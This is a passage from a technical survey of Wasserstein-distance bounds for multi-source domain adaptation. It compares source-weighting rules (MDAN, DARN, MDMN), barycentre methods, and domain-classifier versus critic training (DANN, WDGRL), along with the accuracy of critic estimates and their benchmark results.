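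because no hypothesis can do better than λ_j on source j and the target. The minimum of the left-hand side is λ_α, so λ_α ≥ Σ α_j·λ_j. The weighted sum may use a different best hypothesis for each source, while the mixture needs one that suits all of them.

This can outweigh the gain in distance. Suppose that all the target mass is at 0, where the probability of label 1 is 0.5. Two sources sit at 0.1, but their pathologists disagree, so the probability is 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. With K = 1, the hypothesis 0.5 + x fits the target and the first source perfectly, and 0.5 − x does the same for the target and the second source, so λ_1 = λ_2 = 0. No single hypothesis fits both sources, so λ_α is 0.1 with equal weights. Pooling does not reduce the distance, because both sources are in the same place. The constant hypothesis 0.5 has a weighted source error of 0.1 and a distance term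 of 0.2. Adding the λ terms gives 0.3 for the weighted-sum bound and 0.4 for the mixture bound.

Neither the pairwise nor the combined bound is always tighter, and we cannot tell which is tighter in a given case without target labels. *Theoretical Guarantees for Domain Adaptation with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022) therefore gives both, using a Wasserstein distance based on transporting groups of points.

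Li, Murias and colleagues (2018), in *Extracting Relationships by Multi-Domain Matching*, use the mixture form for their network, MDMN. Their distance is the largest gap between a function's average over the mixture and its average over the target, among functions with limited slope and values between 0 and 1. This distance never exceeds total variation or the slope limit times W1, so it is at least as tight as the better of the two distance terms compared earlier. But Li and colleagues assume that the labelling functions are Lipschitz, which the proof of Shen and colleagues did not need. They argue that their bound is tighter than MDAN's because an irrelevant source with little weight adds little to it, whereas a maximum always counts that source in full.

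| Form | Distance term | Joint error | Hospitals or sources it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst source | largest W1 | one hypothesis for the target and the worst source | all sources close to the target |
| Weighted sum | average of the W1s | a separate hypothesis for each source | some sources close, labels in conflict |
| Mixture | W1 of the pooled sources | one hypothesis for all sources | sources that each cover part of the target |

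### Choosing the weights

If we ignore sampling error, the weighted-sum bound is linear in α, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the source with the smallest b_j. In the table, that source is hospital A.

Sampling error rewards spreading the weight. Suppose there are n labelled examples in total and source j supplies a share β_j of them. The variance of its measured error is proportional to at most 1/(β_j·n), so the variance of the weighted average is proportional to at most

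(1/n)·Σ α_j²/β_j.

The theorem of Redko and colleagues includes the square root of this sum, multiplied by a constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least 1, and it equals 1 when α_j = β_j for every source, so that every example counts equally. If all the weight goes to source j, the sum is 1/β_j, as if the other sources' examples did not exist. *Algorithm-Dependent Bounds for Representation Learning of Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives nearly the same sum, with an extra term for the number of target examples, for the error in estimating W1 between a mixture and the target. Spreading the weight can therefore steady both the measured distance and the measured source error.

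Wen, Greiner and Schuurmans (2020), in *Domain Aggregation Networks for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, turn this trade-off into a rule for setting α. Their theorem is a weighted-sum bound based on the discrepancy distance, which is at most 2K·W1 for a K-Lipschitz class, so a Wasserstein version follows directly. With m examples from each source and losses no larger than M, the sampling term is

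‖α‖·M·√(log(1/δ)/(2m)),

where ‖α‖ is the square root of Σ α_j² and δ is the probability that the bound fails. They call m/‖α‖² the effective sample size. It is m when one source has all the weight and k·m when k sources share it equally.

Let g_j be the part of source j's bound that the learner can measure, its source error plus its distance term. Their network, DARN, chooses the weights that minimise

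Σ α_j·g_j + τ‖α‖,

where τ stands for everything that multiplies ‖α‖. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one source to another must leave the total unchanged, so there is a number t such that

g_j + τ·α_j/‖α‖ = t

for every source with positive weight. Hence α_j is proportional to t − g_j. Any source with g_j of t or more gets no weight. To find t, square both sides of τ·α_j/‖α‖ = t − g_j and add over the sources in use, which shows that the squares of t − g_j must sum to τ². Wen and colleagues find the equivalent threshold in their notation by binary search. The threshold has a simple meaning. If we multiply the displayed equation by α_j and add over the sources, the left-hand side becomes the whole objective and the right-hand side becomes t, so t is the value of the minimised bound.

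Suppose two sources have g_1 = 0.20 and g_2 = 0.25, with 150 labelled patches from each. If M = 1 and δ = 0.05, τ is about 0.10.

| Weights | Average of g | Sampling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.071 | 0.296 |
| 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.216 | 0.076 | 0.291 |

The last row is the optimum, where t = 0.291. The two sources fall below t by 0.091 and 0.041, and their weights are in that ratio. If g_2 were 0.30 or more, the gap between the sources would be at least τ, and the best choice would be to use the first source alone.

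Wen and colleagues assume equal sample sizes, but the same calculation works for unequal ones and gives weights proportional to β_j·(t − g_j). Suppose the closer source has 30 of the 300 patches. It gets about 17% of the weight, and the more distant source, with 270 patches, gets 83%. The total is 0.314, compared with 0.424 for the closer source alone and 0.325 for the more distant one alone.

The rule behaves differently on the hospital benchmark, which has about 100,000 patches per training hospital. At that scale, τ is about 0.004, so a second hospital gets weight only if its g is within about 0.004 of the best hospital's. Following the bound literally would therefore mean training almost entirely on one hospital.

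Part of the reason is a loose step in the proof. The theorem has another term for finite samples, the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the hypothesis class can fit random labels on m examples. Wen and colleagues bound it for each source separately and then average, so spreading the weight does not reduce it, even though a rich class overfits less on a larger pooled sample. Redko and colleagues' theorem has a similar term, which does not depend on α when the sources are the same size. DARN omits the Rademacher term and treats τ as a hyperparameter, so its rule keeps the form of the bound but not its numerical guarantee.

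Choosing α from the data also creates a problem, because a bound for one weighting fixed in advance does not automatically cover a weighting chosen using the same samples that measure the errors. Redko and colleagues state their theorem for a fixed α, and the proof by Wen and colleagues also assumes a given α, but DARN recalculates α from those samples throughout training. Requiring the bound to hold simultaneously over a fine grid of possible weights would fix this but make the sampling term larger.

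The measurable part g_j also leaves out the disagreement between labels. A hospital whose images closely match the target's can get a large weight even if its pathologists label by a different rule. The source error gives some protection, because one shared hypothesis has to fit all the sources and a hospital that contradicts the others will have a high error. But if the target follows that hospital's rule, the weights will shift away from the source whose labels match the target's.

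### Opposite rules in practice

MDAN's smoother version weights the sources in the opposite order. Zhao and colleagues make each source's weight proportional to the exponential of its combined error and distance, so "the larger the error from one domain", the larger its weight. For the three hospitals, this rule with a sharpness constant of 10 gives hospital C about 98% of the weight, whereas DARN with τ = 0.10 gives all of it to hospital A.

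The two rules solve different problems. For a fixed network, the bound is lowest when the weight goes to the best sources. MDAN's rule approximates the worst-source form and applies during training, when the network's features can still change. Putting weight on the worst source then trains the network to fit that source and bring it closer to the target. This makes sense if every source can be brought close to the target, but if a source is irrelevant, the training devoted to it is wasted.

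MDMN gives more weight to sources whose estimated distance to the target is small, but pairwise distances are not enough to find the best mixture. In the earlier example with sources at 0 and 2, a third source at 1 would also be at distance 1 from the target, so a rule based on pairwise distances would give each source a weight of 1/3. A third of the mixture's mass would then be at 1 and have to move a distance of 1, so the mixture's distance to the target would be 1/3. Leaving out the third source would reduce it to 0. To find that solution, the learner has to minimise the mixture's distance over α directly. This distance is convex in α, so its minimum can lie at a mixture of several sources even without a sampling term. Turrisi and colleagues learn their weights this way, for mixtures of inputs and labels together, and leave regularising the weights to future work.

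Wen and colleagues compared the methods using the same network structure, with 20 runs for each target. On four datasets of digit images, DARN averaged 83.4% accuracy, MDAN 81.1% and MDMN 80.9%. On Office-Home, which has photographs and drawings of objects in 65 classes, DARN averaged 76.3%, MDAN 74.8% and MDMN 75.3%. On Amazon product reviews, DARN and MDMN tied at 83.6%, and MDAN averaged 83.3%. DARN's rule was therefore slightly more accurate on images, while all three methods performed nearly the same on reviews.

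The weights differed more than the scores. On the reviews, MDMN sometimes jumped from putting all its weight on one source to putting it all on another. DARN's weights changed smoothly, and it kept higher weights between electronics and kitchen appliances, two categories with overlapping products. We would expect jumps from a rule that doesn't reward spreading weight across sources, since a small change in the estimated distances can change which source is closest.

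The same experiments included a network that pooled all the sources and used one domain classifier to compare the pool with the target. This network, which is close to the mixture form with equal weights, averaged 77.6% on digits and 66.7% on Office-Home, about the same as training on the pooled sources with no adaptation (77.7% and 66.9%). The form with the smallest distance term therefore did worst as a training method. The pooled network also could not adjust its source weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance term, but it shows that a tighter distance term need not make a better objective.

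### When does another source worsen the guarantee?

Whether an extra source helps depends on the form of the bound and on whether the weights can adjust. If we fix the hypothesis and re-optimise the weights in the weighted-sum bound, an extra source cannot raise the minimum, because we can give it zero weight. With equal sample sizes, it lowers the minimum exactly when its g is below the current t. In the two-source example, t is 0.291, so a third hospital with g = 0.30 would not lower the bound. One with g = 0.28 would lower it slightly, even though its g is higher than that of either existing hospital.

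With equal weights, adding a source can raise the bound. Suppose the first source has g = 0.20 and τ = 0.10. Adding an equally large source and weighting both equally reduces the sampling term by 0.029 but raises the average of g by half the gap between the two sources' g values. The bound therefore rises once the gap exceeds about 0.059. At g_2 = 0.32, for instance, it rises from 0.300 to 0.331. For gaps between 0.059 and 0.10, a small enough weight on the new source would lower the bound, but equal weighting raises it.

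In the mixture form, a source that looks poor alone can help if it covers a part of the target that the other sources miss. For example, if the target is split equally between 0 and 2, combining a source at 0 with one at 2 in equal weights reduces the distance to 0, although each source alone is at distance 1. However, adding a source can raise λ_α if its labels conflict with those of the existing sources.

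### The barycentre route

Redko and colleagues also propose replacing the sources with a Wasserstein barycentre, a single distribution whose weighted average distance to the sources is as small as possible. Unlike a mixture, it averages the positions of the points. If one source has all its mass at 0 and the other has all its mass at 2, their equal mixture has half its mass at each point. The usual barycentre, which minimises the average squared transport distance, has all its mass at 1. If these numbers measured how darkly slides were stained, the mixture would contain pale and dark slides, while the barycentre would contain slides of medium darkness.

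The proposal starts from the triangle inequality. For any intermediate distribution μ,

Σ α_j·W1(μ_j, μ_T) ≤ Σ α_j·W1(μ_j, μ) + N·W1(μ, μ_T),

where N is the number of sources. Redko and colleagues suggest making the right-hand side small by finding a barycentre of the sources and then transporting it to the target. The factor N comes from replacing each α_j with 1. It is unnecessary, because the weights sum to 1 and the last term can simply be W1(μ, μ_T).

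Even without the extra factor, going through an intermediate distribution μ cannot improve on the direct weighted sum, because the inequality holds for every μ. In the example with sources at 0 and 2, the average distance from the sources to the barycentre at 1 is 1, and the distance from the barycentre to the target is also 1. The total is 2 (or 3 with the factor N), compared with 1 for the direct weighted sum and 0 for the mixture. Choosing μ = μ_T gives equality, so the best intermediate distribution is the target itself, which has no labels. Using a barycentre can therefore be justified only on algorithmic grounds.

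Combining the sources into a barycentre is reasonable because the barycentre can carry labels and serve as one synthetic training set, which then needs only one transport to the target. Montesuma and Mboula proposed such a method in 2021. According to *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell, 2025), the method computes the barycentre of the sources, moves its points to the target using a transport plan, and trains a classifier on the moved points with their labels.

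Computing the barycentre is the most computationally demanding step, and the 2025 paper presents an algorithm meant to reduce the computation. The algorithm starts with points of random noise. At each step it draws a small batch from every source, calculates the transport plans from the current points to the batches, and moves the points in the direction that reduces the weighted sum of squared distances. In the labelled version, the distance between two points also includes the difference between their labels, which increases the distance between a tumour patch and a normal one. Optional penalties discourage ambiguous labels and push points of different classes apart. On a synthetic dataset, using batches and a graphics processor made the computation 2 to 50 times faster than an older method that handles all the samples at once.

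For the adaptation tests, Montesuma and colleagues first trained a feature extractor on the labelled sources, then used only its feature vectors. The table shows average target accuracy in per cent. The last column gives results for GMM-DaDiL, an earlier method that learns an approximate barycentre to match the target directly.

| Benchmark | No adaptation | New method, no labels in the distance | New method, labels in the distance | GMM-DaDiL |
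|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 31 (images) | 86.4 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| Office-Home (images) | 76.0 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| BCI-CIV-2a (neuroscience) | 50.3 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.1 |
| ISRUC (neuroscience) | 76.6 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 75.5 |
| TEP (chemical engineering) | 78.5 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 86.9 |

The labelled version improved on no adaptation by 2.5 to 8.4 percentage points and was the best or joint best of the barycentre methods on every benchmark. GMM-DaDiL still outperformed it on both image benchmarks. GMM-DaDiL addresses the distance from the barycentre to the target by building the intermediate distribution to match the target from the start.

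Montesuma and colleagues conclude that including labels in the distance is essential for adaptation. Their results suggest a weaker claim, since the version without labels was at most 1.9 points behind and scored the same on BCI-CIV-2a. They offer a good explanation for the small gap. The feature extractor had already learned to separate the classes from the source labels, so transport between nearby points tended to keep the classes apart even when the distance ignored labels.

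## How does a domain discriminator estimate the distance and reduce it?

Every form of the bound contains a distance between feature distributions. A discriminator estimates this distance so that the feature extractor can be trained to reduce it by gradient descent. Domain classifiers and critics estimate different distances, which affects how useful the gradients are for training the extractor when the domains are far apart.

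### What each discriminator measures

Let p be the density of the source features and q that of the target features. A domain classifier outputs D(z), its probability that the feature vector z came from the source. Training with cross-entropy maximises

E_S[log D(z)] + E_T[log(1 − D(z))].

A single point z contributes p·log D + q·log(1 − D), which is largest when D = p/(p + q). With this D, the objective integrated over z equals 2·JS(p, q) − 2·log 2, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their equal mixture. JS is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions that do not overlap.

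Once the domains stop overlapping, JS no longer depends on how far apart they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, with one distribution entirely at 0 and the other at t. JS is log 2 for every t except 0, so it doesn't change when t moves from 10 to 1, and the extractor gets no gradient. W1 is |t|, which falls steadily as the domains get closer.

Shen and colleagues extend the argument to domains that overlap slightly. The gradient that reaches a source feature z through the domain classifier is (1 − D(z)) times the slope of the classifier's log-odds. Suppose both domains are normal with standard deviation 1 and means m apart. The log-odds then have slope m, and at the source mean 1 − D is 1/(1 + e^(m²/2)). The gradient there falls from about 0.38 when m = 1 to 0.0013 when m = 4, while the best critic has slope 1 in both cases.

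The gradient is weak partly because of the choice of loss. If we train the extractor with flipped domain labels, so that it maximises log(1 − D) on source features, the factor 1 − D in the gradient becomes D, and the gradient at m = 4 is about 4. A domain classifier that is far from its optimum can also give a useful gradient.

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is the best-known method that uses a domain classifier. Ajakan and colleagues introduced it in 2014, and Ganin and colleagues developed it further in 2016. DANN places a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so one update trains the two networks in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 2,000 points per domain on which the domain classifier's loss fell to nearly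 0. DANN failed to classify the target data, while their critic-based method succeeded. They call the test "rather restrictive", since they designed it to keep the domains apart.

### Training with a critic

The critic-based method is WDGRL, short for Wasserstein distance guided representation learning. Its objective is

min over extractor and classifier of { L_c + λ·max over f of [gap(f) − γ·penalty(f)] },

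where L_c is the cross-entropy on the source labels, f is the critic, and gap(f) is the critic's average on source features minus its average on target features. In this formula λ is a tuning constant, not the joint error. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 32 labelled source examples and 32 unlabelled target examples, and compute their feature vectors.
2. Update the critic five times to increase gap(f) − γ·penalty(f), with γ = 10.
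3. Update the label classifier to reduce L_c.
4. Update the feature extractor to reduce L_c + λ·gap(f), leaving out the penalty.

Step 4 holds the critic fixed, although the best critic would change with the features. If the critic is optimal, holding it fixed does not change the gradient, because a small change in the best critic changes the gap only to second order. For example, if all source features are at 0 and all target features are at 3, the best critic is f(z) = −z and the gap is 3. Gradient descent then moves the source features up and the target features down, at a rate that does not depend on how far apart they are.

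The penalty is the average of (‖∇f(z)‖ − 1)², where ‖∇f(z)‖ is the steepness of the critic at z, so it discourages slopes either above or below 1. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, explain that the optimal critic has a slope of 1 along the routes of the optimal transport plan. Nobody knows that plan in advance, so Shen and colleagues apply the penalty at the source features, at the target features and at random points on straight lines between pairs of them, which need not follow the optimal routes. Korotin and colleagues cite a proof that the penalised objective solves a different transport problem, one with congestion.

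Five critic updates per round is a compromise. The estimate of W1 is accurate only if the critic is close to optimal before the other network changes, which is why the algorithm in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) has a similar inner loop. However, *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) points out that critics rarely converge, and that one that did would overfit the training sample. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that WDGRL takes longer to train than DANN.

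### Several sources

MDAN, the multi-source network of Zhao and colleagues, uses domain classifiers, one for each source. Source i gets a score equal to its source error minus the lowest error with which its domain classifier separates it from the target. A source has a high score if the network predicts its labels badly or if its features are easy to tell from the target's. The hard-max version computes every score, then updates the network using only the source with the highest one. This wastes the computation spent on the other sources, so Zhao and colleagues also propose a smoothed objective,

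(1/γ)·log Σ exp(γ·score_i),

where γ is now a sharpness constant. The smoothed value exceeds the highest score by at most log(k)/γ for k sources, and its gradient is a weighted average over all of them. The constant matters a great deal. In the three-hospital example, γ = 10 gave hospital C about 98% of the weight. Zhao and colleagues' pseudocode has no γ in its weights, which amounts to setting it to 1, and hospital C then gets only 44%. Replacing the domain classifiers with critics would give the Wasserstein counterpart of this objective.

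MDMN, the network of Li and colleagues, has one critic output per domain, including the target, and these outputs share most of their layers. Each critic compares its domain with a weighted mixture of all the others, so the extractor brings the sources closer to one another as well as to the target. Li and colleagues had medical data in mind, where each patient is a domain and patients with the same diagnosis may share only some symptoms. Matching similar patients lets the network pool their data without having to match dissimilar groups. In the loss, the target's term has weight 1, and the weights of the sources' terms add up to 1.

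The mixture weights come from a softmax over the critic's gaps, which gives closer domains more weight. A sharpness constant of 0 would make the weights equal, and a very large one would put nearly all the weight on the nearest domain. The network recalculates the gaps in every batch and smooths them, keeping 90% of the old value.

These gaps can be misleading because the target's critic trains against the current mixture of sources, not against each source separately. Suppose the target is at (0, 0), source A at (1, 0) and source B at (0, 5), and A has all the weight. One optimal critic is f(x, y) = −x. It gives A a gap of 1 and B a gap of 0, so the softmax would move weight to B, which is five times as far from the target. This may contribute to the sudden jumps in MDMN's weights that Wen and colleagues observed. A reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper raised the general problem that nothing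 guarantees the method will identify the irrelevant sources. To address another concern, the rescaling of features, Li and colleagues suggest batch normalisation, which keeps the features' scale constant, but they say it was unnecessary in practice.

### What the experiments found

Shen and colleagues compared WDGRL with DANN and with two methods that have no discriminator, MMD minimisation and CORAL, which matches the covariances of the features. The Amazon data contain 2,000 labelled reviews in each of four categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances). The model classifies each review as positive or negative. Training on one category and testing on another gives 12 tasks. Office-Caltech has photographs of ten kinds of object from four collections, which also gives 12 tasks. Shen and colleagues ran these with two kinds of input features. The table shows average target accuracy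 in per cent.

| Dataset | Source only | MMD | DANN | CORAL | WDGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 77.84 | 81.22 | 80.74 | 82.16 | 82.43 |
| Office-Caltech, neural-network features | 85.44 | 92.03 | 87.67 | 90.76 | 92.74 |
| Office-Caltech, older SURF features | 43.4 | 45.95 | 46.57 | 46.10 | 47.25 |
| Email spam | 75.63 | 87.00 | 86.98 | 84.45 | 89.90 |
| Newsgroup posts | 83.36 | 94.11 | 95.47 | 93.00 | 95.77 |

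WDGRL beat DANN on all 12 Amazon tasks and on 9 of the 12 Office-Caltech tasks with neural-network features. Its lead over the best method without a discriminator was much smaller, at 0.27 points on Amazon and 0.71 on Office-Caltech. Shen and colleagues reported each method's best results from a grid search over hyperparameters, presumably chosen by target accuracy. A user without target labels would have to choose by label-free scores instead. Choosing by the ones that Xiong and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on average, which is more than WDGRL's lead over DANN on any of these datasets.

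The comparison between WDGRL and DANN also changes more than the loss. WDGRL limits the discriminator's slope and updates the discriminator five times per round, whereas DANN updates everything together. Evidence from image generation suggests that the slope limit may matter more than the loss. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones, and a Wasserstein GAN uses a critic as the discriminator. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) limited the discriminator's slope to 1 in both an ordinary GAN and a Wasserstein GAN. Both improved on a small two-dimensional task, although the ordinary GAN's loss has no theoretical connection to W1. The paper also cites a large study in which well-tuned ordinary GANs performed about as well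 as Wasserstein GANs.

Zhao and colleagues tested MDAN on images of digits, using 20,000 labelled images from each of three sources and 9,000 target test images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M puts them on coloured backgrounds, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. The fourth dataset, which contains computer-generated digits, was always a source.

| Target | Pooled sources, no adaptation | DANN, pooled sources | DANN, best single source | MDAN, hard-max | MDAN, smoothed | Trained on target labels |
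|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.8 | 92.5 | 96.7 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| MNIST-M | 56.1 | 65.1 | 59.1 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 90.1 |
| SVHN | 77.1 | 77.6 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 89.8 |

The smoothed version beat the hard-max version on every target. On SVHN, DANN trained on a single source did slightly better than both, but Zhao and colleagues chose that source by its target accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also counted vehicles in video from city cameras, adding source cameras in order of their similarity to the target camera. The frames contain about 20 vehicles on average. For one target, the smoothed version's average error fell from 1.71 vehicles per frame with two sources to 1.19 with five, then rose to 1.30 with seven. They connect the rise to their worst-source theorem. But the error of the network without adaptation also rose, from 1.55 with three or four sources to 1.76 with seven,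 so the rise in MDAN's error may come more from the added data than from how MDAN combines sources.

Li and colleagues ran a similar digit test with USPS, a set of handwritten postal digits, in place of the computer-generated digits. They included ADDA, a method by Tzeng and colleagues that uses a domain classifier and trains the extractor with flipped labels.

| Target | No adaptation | DANN | ADDA | MDAN | MDMN |
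|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| MNIST-M | 60.8 | 68.8 | 80.3 | 68.5 | 83.8 |
| USPS | 89.4 | 89.3 | 85.2 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| SVHN | 43.7 | 50.1 | 43.5 | 50.5 | 53.1 |

MDMN's largest lead over MDAN, 15.3 points, is on MNIST-M. ADDA comes within 3.5 points of MDMN there without a critic, but it does worse than no adaptation on the other three targets. On recordings of brain activity, MDMN identified the emotions of 15 people with 60.6% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for MDAN and 49.3% without adaptation. It identified the stage of treatment for 22 children in an autism trial with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for MDAN and 62.1% without adaptation. One reviewer asked for an experiment that separates the effect of the critics from that of the source weights, since MDMN differs from MDAN in both. In a later comparison by Wen and colleagues, MDMN and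 MDAN scored almost the same on digits.

Recent work mostly makes other comparisons. *Mutual Regression Distance* (2025) tested several distances, but no domain classifier, as training losses on four tasks from Office-31, another set of object photographs. Average accuracy was 74.5% without adaptation, 78.4% with MMD, 79.9% with the Wasserstein distance and 83.0% with the paper's new distance. *Adaptive Hardness-driven Augmentation and Alignment Strategies for Multi-Source Domain Adaptations* (2025) still lists DANN on pooled sources as a baseline. On the two hardest of four targets, DANN reached 94.8% and 89.7%, compared with 86.1% and 87.8% without adaptation and 98.4% and 96.0% for the best newer methods listed.

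Better alignment does not always produce a usable classifier. *MASH-Bench* (2026) used DANN to classify mass-shooting risk across several data sources. On the hardest source, the unadapted model found none of the cases in the highest risk class. DANN ranked that source's cases better, but its predictions remained mostly false positives, and its recall on another source fell by 0.22.

*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (Montesuma, 2026) trains one network that can produce the barycentre of the sources for any source weights. The method had the best average rank among 15 methods on ten adaptation benchmarks. Part of the network estimates a dual function, much as a critic does, but without a slope penalty. The c-transform derives a second function from the first, and a smoothing term softly enforces the constraint that links them.

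### Why a trained critic does not certify the bound

To guarantee a limit on target error, we need W1 or a larger number. W1 is the largest gap that any function obeying the slope limit achieves, so a critic that obeys the limit underestimates W1 unless it is the best possible critic. In the earlier example with K = 1 and a bound of 0.47, a critic that found only 60% of the distance would give a bound of 0.31, and the target error could be higher than that. A critic can fall short because it has too few parameters to represent the best function or because training stops too early.

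Adversarial training tends to make the shortfall worse. The extractor is trained to reduce the critic's estimate. It can do this by bringing the domains closer together or by producing features on which the critic underestimates the distance, and the training curve looks the same in both cases.

A critic that breaks the slope limit can instead overestimate W1, since a function with slope 3 can have a gap of up to 3·W1. The penalty limits the slope only on average and only at the points where training applies it. *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency* (2025) applies it at source and target features but not between them. If the source is at 0 and the target at 1, a critic could have slope 1 near both points and climb by 100 in between. Its penalty would be 0 and its gap about 100, although W1 is 1.

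*Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which introduced critics to image generation, noted that the critic's loss estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance only up to a constant factor, and that the critic's limited capacity makes it hard to know how close the estimate is. The critic's loss fell as the generated images improved, whereas an ordinary GAN's estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed flat or rose.

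Stanczuk and colleagues measured the error directly. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and used a linear programme to calculate the exact W1 between them, which was 41.21. They then trained critics with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates on the same sets. To correct for slopes above 1, they divided each critic's gap by the steepest slope they found. The corrected estimates were about ten times too small across a range of settings. This task was easier than adversarial training, in which the distributions keep changing and the critic gets only a few updates between changes. When they trained a full Wasserstein GAN on a two-dimensional mixture of eight normal distributions, the corrected estimate was 6.92 times too small at the end of training.

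Korotin and colleagues built test cases with known answers. They started from a function with slope 1 and moved each image in a straight line along which that function changes at a rate of 1. This makes the function an optimal critic by construction, and W1 is the average distance moved. The table shows their estimates for two pairs of image distributions, without correction for slope. Agreement is the cosine between the trained critic's gradient and the correct one, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

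| Method | CelebA faces, true W1 58.24 | CIFAR-10, true W1 29.66 | Agreement, CelebA | Agreement, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | far above 100 | far above 100 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Gradient penalty | 212.07 | 66.25 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Spectral normalisation | 178.77 | 20.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Learned transport map | 37.92 | 24.29 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Weight clipping keeps each of the critic's weights within a small range, and spectral normalisation rescales each layer to limit how much it can stretch distances. Another method trains a second network to move points from one distribution to the other.

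In Korotin and colleagues' tests, the gradient penalty overestimated W1 by factors of 3.6 and 2.2. This does not contradict Stanczuk and colleagues' underestimates, because they divided by the critic's steepest slope and Korotin and colleagues did not. A function with slope at most 1 cannot have a gap larger than W1, so the critic in the CelebA test must have had a slope of at least 3.6 somewhere. Dividing by the steepest slope overcorrects, because one steep spot shrinks the whole estimate.

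The critics' gradient directions were much more accurate than their estimates of W1. Korotin and colleagues conclude that these critics are poor estimators of W1 but can still help to minimise it, since training uses only the gradient. This supports WDGRL as a training method, with some reservations. WDGRL's feature vectors have 100 or 500 coordinates and need not resemble natural images. On synthetic distributions with 128 coordinates, the gradient penalty's agreement with the correct gradient direction fell from 0.92 to 0.56 as the correct critic became more complicated. Korotin and colleagues also report only one training run per test.

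Better estimates of W1 do not necessarily give better training. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, found that the c-transform estimated W1 between samples more accurately than the gradient penalty but did not produce the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger network and got blurry faces from the c-transform and realistic ones from the gradient penalty. They attribute this to pixel-by-pixel distance, under which a blurred average can be closer to a set of photographs than other real photographs are. Domain adaptation measures distance between learned features, so this problem need not arise.

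Newer work has not removed the difficulty. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) calls the gradient penalty the currently preferred way to impose the slope limit, but says this step "remains unsatisfactory". *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proposes networks whose slope never exceeds 1 and that can approximate any function with that property. These networks would prevent overestimates from steep critics and remove the limit on capacity, but training could still fail to find the best function.

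### Does the bound need the full Wasserstein distance?

An underestimate of W1 may be harmless, because the proof only needs an upper bound on G, the difference between the target and source averages of |h − h*|. W1 is the largest such difference over all functions with a limited slope, most of which do not have the form |h − h′| for two hypotheses h and h′. A critic that misses the best function overall could still give a difference at least as large as every function of that form, and its estimate would then bound G.

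Suppose each feature vector has one coordinate for staining and one for cell shape, the domains differ by 5 in staining and not at all in shape, and every hypothesis uses only shape. Then W1 is 5, but G is 0 for every pair of hypotheses. A critic restricted to the shape coordinate would give a distance of 0, which is the right value for the bound even though it is far from W1. Li and colleagues' theorem also restricts the functions it considers, though less tightly, to those with values between 0 and 1, but the critics they train have no such limit.

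This reply solves the problem of limited capacity if the critic can represent every |h − h′|. We could guarantee that by building the critic from two copies of the label classifier and taking the absolute difference of their outputs. WDGRL's critic is an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and Shen and colleagues do not show that it can represent all these functions. Incomplete training also remains a problem, because the bound uses the largest gap over all pairs of hypotheses, and gradient ascent may find a pair with a smaller gap. The largest gap is the discrepancy distance, and one reason for using W1 was that this distance is hard to compute.

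Transport plans avoid this problem because the average transport distance under any plan is at least W1, so an imperfect plan overestimates it. After training, we can freeze the feature extractor and compute W1 between the two samples of feature vectors with a linear programme, as Stanczuk and colleagues did for their photographs. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the classifier's layers gives an upper limit on K. The resulting distance term is valid for the two samples, however badly the critic was trained.

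## How much data does it take to know the distance?

A linear programme gives the exact distance between two samples of feature vectors, but the bound uses the distance between the populations they were drawn from. The empirical distance, written Ŵ below, tends to be larger. For example, if we draw two samples from the same distribution, the true distance is 0. But their points will almost never coincide, so turning one sample into the other means moving mass, and Ŵ is positive.

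The excess is small in simple cases. If both distributions have half their mass at 0 and half at 1, then Ŵ is the difference between the two samples' shares of ones. This difference averages about 0.056 with 100 points in each sample, and quadrupling both sample sizes halves it.

In high dimensions the excess is much larger, because a sample leaves most of the space empty. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) shows this by dividing a cube into roughly as many cells as there are sample points. Many cells contain no sample point, so the probability mass in them must be moved to sample points in other cells.

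Balls give an explicit number. Let both domains be uniform on a d-dimensional ball of diameter 1, with n points sampled from each. The region within r of one source point fills at most a fraction (2r)^d of the ball, so the regions around all n source points fill at most n·(2r)^d. A target point therefore lies more than r from every source point with probability at least 1 − n·(2r)^d. Integrating this over r, up to the point where it reaches 0, shows that the average distance from a target point to its nearest source point is at least

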